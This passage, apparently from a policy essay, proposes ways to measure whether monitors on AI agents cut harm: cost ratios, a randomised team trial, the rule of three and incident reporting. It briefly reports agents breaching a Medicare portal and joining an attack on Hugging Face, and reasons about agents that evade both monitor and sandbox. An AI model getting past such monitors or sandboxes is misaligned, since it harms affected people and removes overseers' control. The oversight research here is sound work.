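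Researchers would also have to keep the tools, instructions and test systems the same, because a different interface can change an agent's performance even with the same model, according to evidence cited by Zhu and Cai. The tasks are harder to keep constant. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities it tests are also getting harder to measure. If a new agent finishes 99 of 100 tasks with or without a monitor, the gap has disappeared only because the tasks are too easy. Researchers could add harder tasks and run the older agents on those as well.

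The test should include models that companies use only internally, since some of the most capable agents may never go on sale. Redwood Research suggests that the reports it proposes cover every general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best model publicly available six months earlier, and the same rule would work here.

Estimates of the cost of monitoring should include computing, setting up the monitor, reviewing its alarms and waiting for its decisions. Existing figures range from about 1 percent of running costs for Anthropic's conversation classifiers to about 20 percent for OpenAI's internal monitoring, but they do not show a trend because they describe different systems. The percentage can rise even if monitoring gets no more expensive. If an agent's own cost falls from $1 to 50 cents a task and the monitor still costs 5 cents, monitoring rises from 5 to 10 percent of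 the agent's cost. Researchers should therefore also report the cost of monitoring as a share of the task's value.

The share of actions that need a person can mislead in the opposite direction. If an agent takes 100 actions and asks for help with five of them, the share is 5 percent. A newer agent might do the same job in 500 smaller actions and ask the same five questions, which lowers the share to 1 percent without saving people any time. Minutes of human attention per finished task would be a better measure. Researchers could also place a few harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the requests to check that people are still reading what they approve.

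Insurers would need a lot of data before their prices became good evidence about monitoring. If 2 percent of companies without monitors make a claim each year, and monitoring halves that rate, an insurer needs about 2,450 company-years in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Until then, an insurer may be offering a discount only to attract customers. The discount should also come from an insurer with no financial interest in the monitor, which would exclude a firm that sells the monitor and the insurance together. An auditor's approval is weaker evidence than a lower premium, because the auditor usually doesn't pay if the monitor fails to prevent harm.

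### A random trial of monitoring

Companies that choose to buy monitors differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what the monitors did. A large software company could avoid this problem by drawing lots among its own teams. It should assign whole teams, because engineers who share code would also share the monitor's benefits. Before the draw, it could match teams by how much they already use agents and how often they change live software, then divide each set of matched teams among three groups:

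- **Current practice:** Teams keep the approval prompts and other controls they have now, including any rules that let commands run without asking.
- **Monitor with fixed use:** A monitor checks actions before they run and replaces most approval prompts, but the company holds the number and kinds of tasks at the level of the first group.
- **Monitor with free choice:** Teams have the same monitor and may give their agents more tasks and wider access.

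Comparing the first two groups would show the monitor's effect when use stays the same, and comparing the two monitored groups would show what happens when people delegate more in response to the monitor. All three groups would keep backups, spending limits and a ban on actions that could cause disastrous, irreversible harm. An outside committee could stop the trial if one group had far more accidents than the others.

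The main measure of delegation would be the number of finished tasks whose results are still in use 90 days later. The company should count these tasks from its records instead of asking staff how much the agent helps them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had earlier criticised an Anthropic staff survey for problems including its sample size and the framing of its questions.

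The main measure of harm would be the number of incidents per team that expose private data or cost more than $1,000 to fix, including harm to people outside the company. Total dollar losses matter too, but one very large accident could decide that comparison. Reviewers who don't know which group a team belongs to should search every team's records in the same way. If the company relied on the monitor's alarms instead, the monitored teams might appear to cause more harm because the monitor finds more of it.

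The trial should last at least 12 months, so that people have time to get used to the monitor and become complacent. Reviewers would then need another three months to look for harm that nobody had noticed. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. New models will come out during the trial, and every group should receive them on the same day.

The number of teams depends mainly on how often incidents happen. Let H₀ be the expected number of incidents per team per year under current practice and H₁ the number with a monitor. Let v measure how much teams differ in their underlying accident rates, as the standard deviation divided by the average. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

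$$m = 1 + 7.85\,\frac{H_0+H_1+v^2(H_0^2+H_1^2)}{(H_0-H_1)^2}$$

teams. The table assumes that v is 0.5 and that each team has ten engineers whose agents do 2,500 tasks a year under current practice, about one per engineer per working day.

| Incidents under current practice | Incidents per team per year | Teams per group to detect a fall of half | Teams per group to detect a fall of a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
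| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2.5 | 30 | 220 |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 0.25 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 0.025 | 1,900 | 14,200 |

Changes in delegation are easier to detect because every team provides data every day. If the standard deviation of teams' output is half the average, 63 teams per group are enough to detect a 25 percent increase. A trial with 65 teams per group, or 1,950 engineers in all, could answer both questions if incidents occur in about 1 task in 1,000 and monitoring at least halves them. The company of 802 developers that He and colleagues studied would be too small to run the trial alone, but several companies could combine their results.

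Suppose teams under current practice complete 2,500 tasks a year and have 2.5 incidents. If teams with free choice complete 5,000 tasks and have one incident, the optimists are right about this company, because output has doubled and total harm has fallen by 60 percent. If those teams complete 5,000 tasks and still have 2.5 incidents, monitoring has made the agents more useful without reducing total harm. If they complete 2,500 tasks and have fewer incidents, monitoring has made the agents safer, but the optimists were wrong to expect more delegation.

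Teams in different groups might still affect one another. An engineer on an unmonitored team may become more careful after hearing what the monitor caught on another team, or a monitored team may break a service that every team uses. The company could reduce this effect by assigning whole departments to groups instead of individual teams, but it would then have fewer units to compare.

### The rule of three

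The trial can measure incidents that happen fairly often. For very rare ones, the most likely result is that none occur, and the question becomes how much a clean record proves. If an event has a probability p in each task, the chance that it doesn't occur in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

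Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be 95 percent confident that the incident rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 tasks without an incident. If one occurs, the company needs about 474,000 tasks. Each group in the trial above would complete about 162,500 tasks a year at the current pace, so even a year without an incident would show only that the incident rate was below about 1 in 54,000.

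A safe agent can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true incident rate is 1 in a million tasks, a tenth of the maximum allowed, it still has a 26 percent chance of at least one incident in 300,000 tasks.

The rule assumes that the tasks are independent, which is often false for agents that run on the same model. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but their failures were not independent. Similarly, 300,000 tasks on one company's systems may all go well because none of them exposes a flaw that the agents share. Those tasks are then much weaker evidence than 300,000 independent tasks would be.

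No company could run enough tasks to rule out the rarest disasters. To be 95 percent confident that agents cause a catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years, the world would need about 3,000 years of experience without one. More agents would produce more tasks per year, but each task would then have to be proportionately safer. Models also change every few months, so most of the experience would come from systems no longer in use. The trial itself could also cause a catastrophe if the agents were not safe enough.

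Engineers sometimes estimate rare risks by multiplying the chances of the failures that would have to happen together. For example, an agent might attempt a disastrous action in 1 task in 1,000, the monitor might miss 1 such attempt in 100, and the sandbox might fail to contain 1 in 100 of those. If the failures are independent, the combined risk is 1 in 10 million, and researchers can test each part with far fewer than the 30 million tasks needed to test the whole system directly. But an agent capable enough to get past the monitor may be more likely to escape the sandbox too. If the sandbox fails half the time when the monitor does, the risk is 1 in 200,000, fifty times higher.

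Staged tests can provide some of these numbers, since researchers can make attempts at harm as common as they like. However, the experts Taylor and his colleagues interviewed disagree about whether an agent's behaviour in these tests is meaningful evidence. A randomised trial could therefore show whether the benefits of monitoring outweigh its drawbacks in ordinary work, but the case that monitoring prevents catastrophe would still rest on staged tests, near misses and arguments about how failures might combine.

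### Incident reports

Incident reports could supply the harm figures for several of the tests. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (written statement in Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a deleted database would not appear in the reports. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose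 AI defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. Two companies could therefore report different numbers of incidents after identical events.

Incident counts also mean little without the number of actions the agents took. Suppose agents at companies with monitors had 30 incidents in 60 million actions, and agents at companies without them had 10 in 5 million. The monitored agents would have had more incidents but a lower rate, 0.5 per million actions compared with 2. For these tests, reports would also have to state whether a monitor was running and what it did. They should include near misses, which are common enough to compare. Even then, companies with good monitors would notice and report more of their incidents than other companies.

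### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can see records the public never sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

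METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could cause serious harm without being caught. It also proposes examining whether training suppresses evidence of worse misalignment, because a fall in reported incidents might otherwise look like progress. With suitable access, a team doing this work could also measure the output gap, the cost of monitoring and how much human attention agents need. It could check who received a monitor in a randomized trial and how the developer counted the harm.

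Repeated assessments would be the most useful way to track these measures across model generations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR ran a further exercise from August to October. These assessments concern risk, so they would also have to measure useful work to compare the two positions.

Outside reviewers can sometimes see evidence that the public cannot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. By contrast, Anthropic made no redactions to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,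 2026), although it could have blocked publication. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so there was less to redact.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers have given it free access to their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

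Employees must also feel free to talk to the evaluators. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva, covers OpenAI's dismissal of three people in October. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

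Companies could publish what these tests require and still protect many of their secrets. The output gap and the cost of monitoring are ratios, so a company can disclose them without revealing how much computing it has. Before a randomized trial starts, the company and its evaluator could publish the groups, the outcomes they will measure and the trial's length, which would make it harder for either to leave out an unwelcome result.
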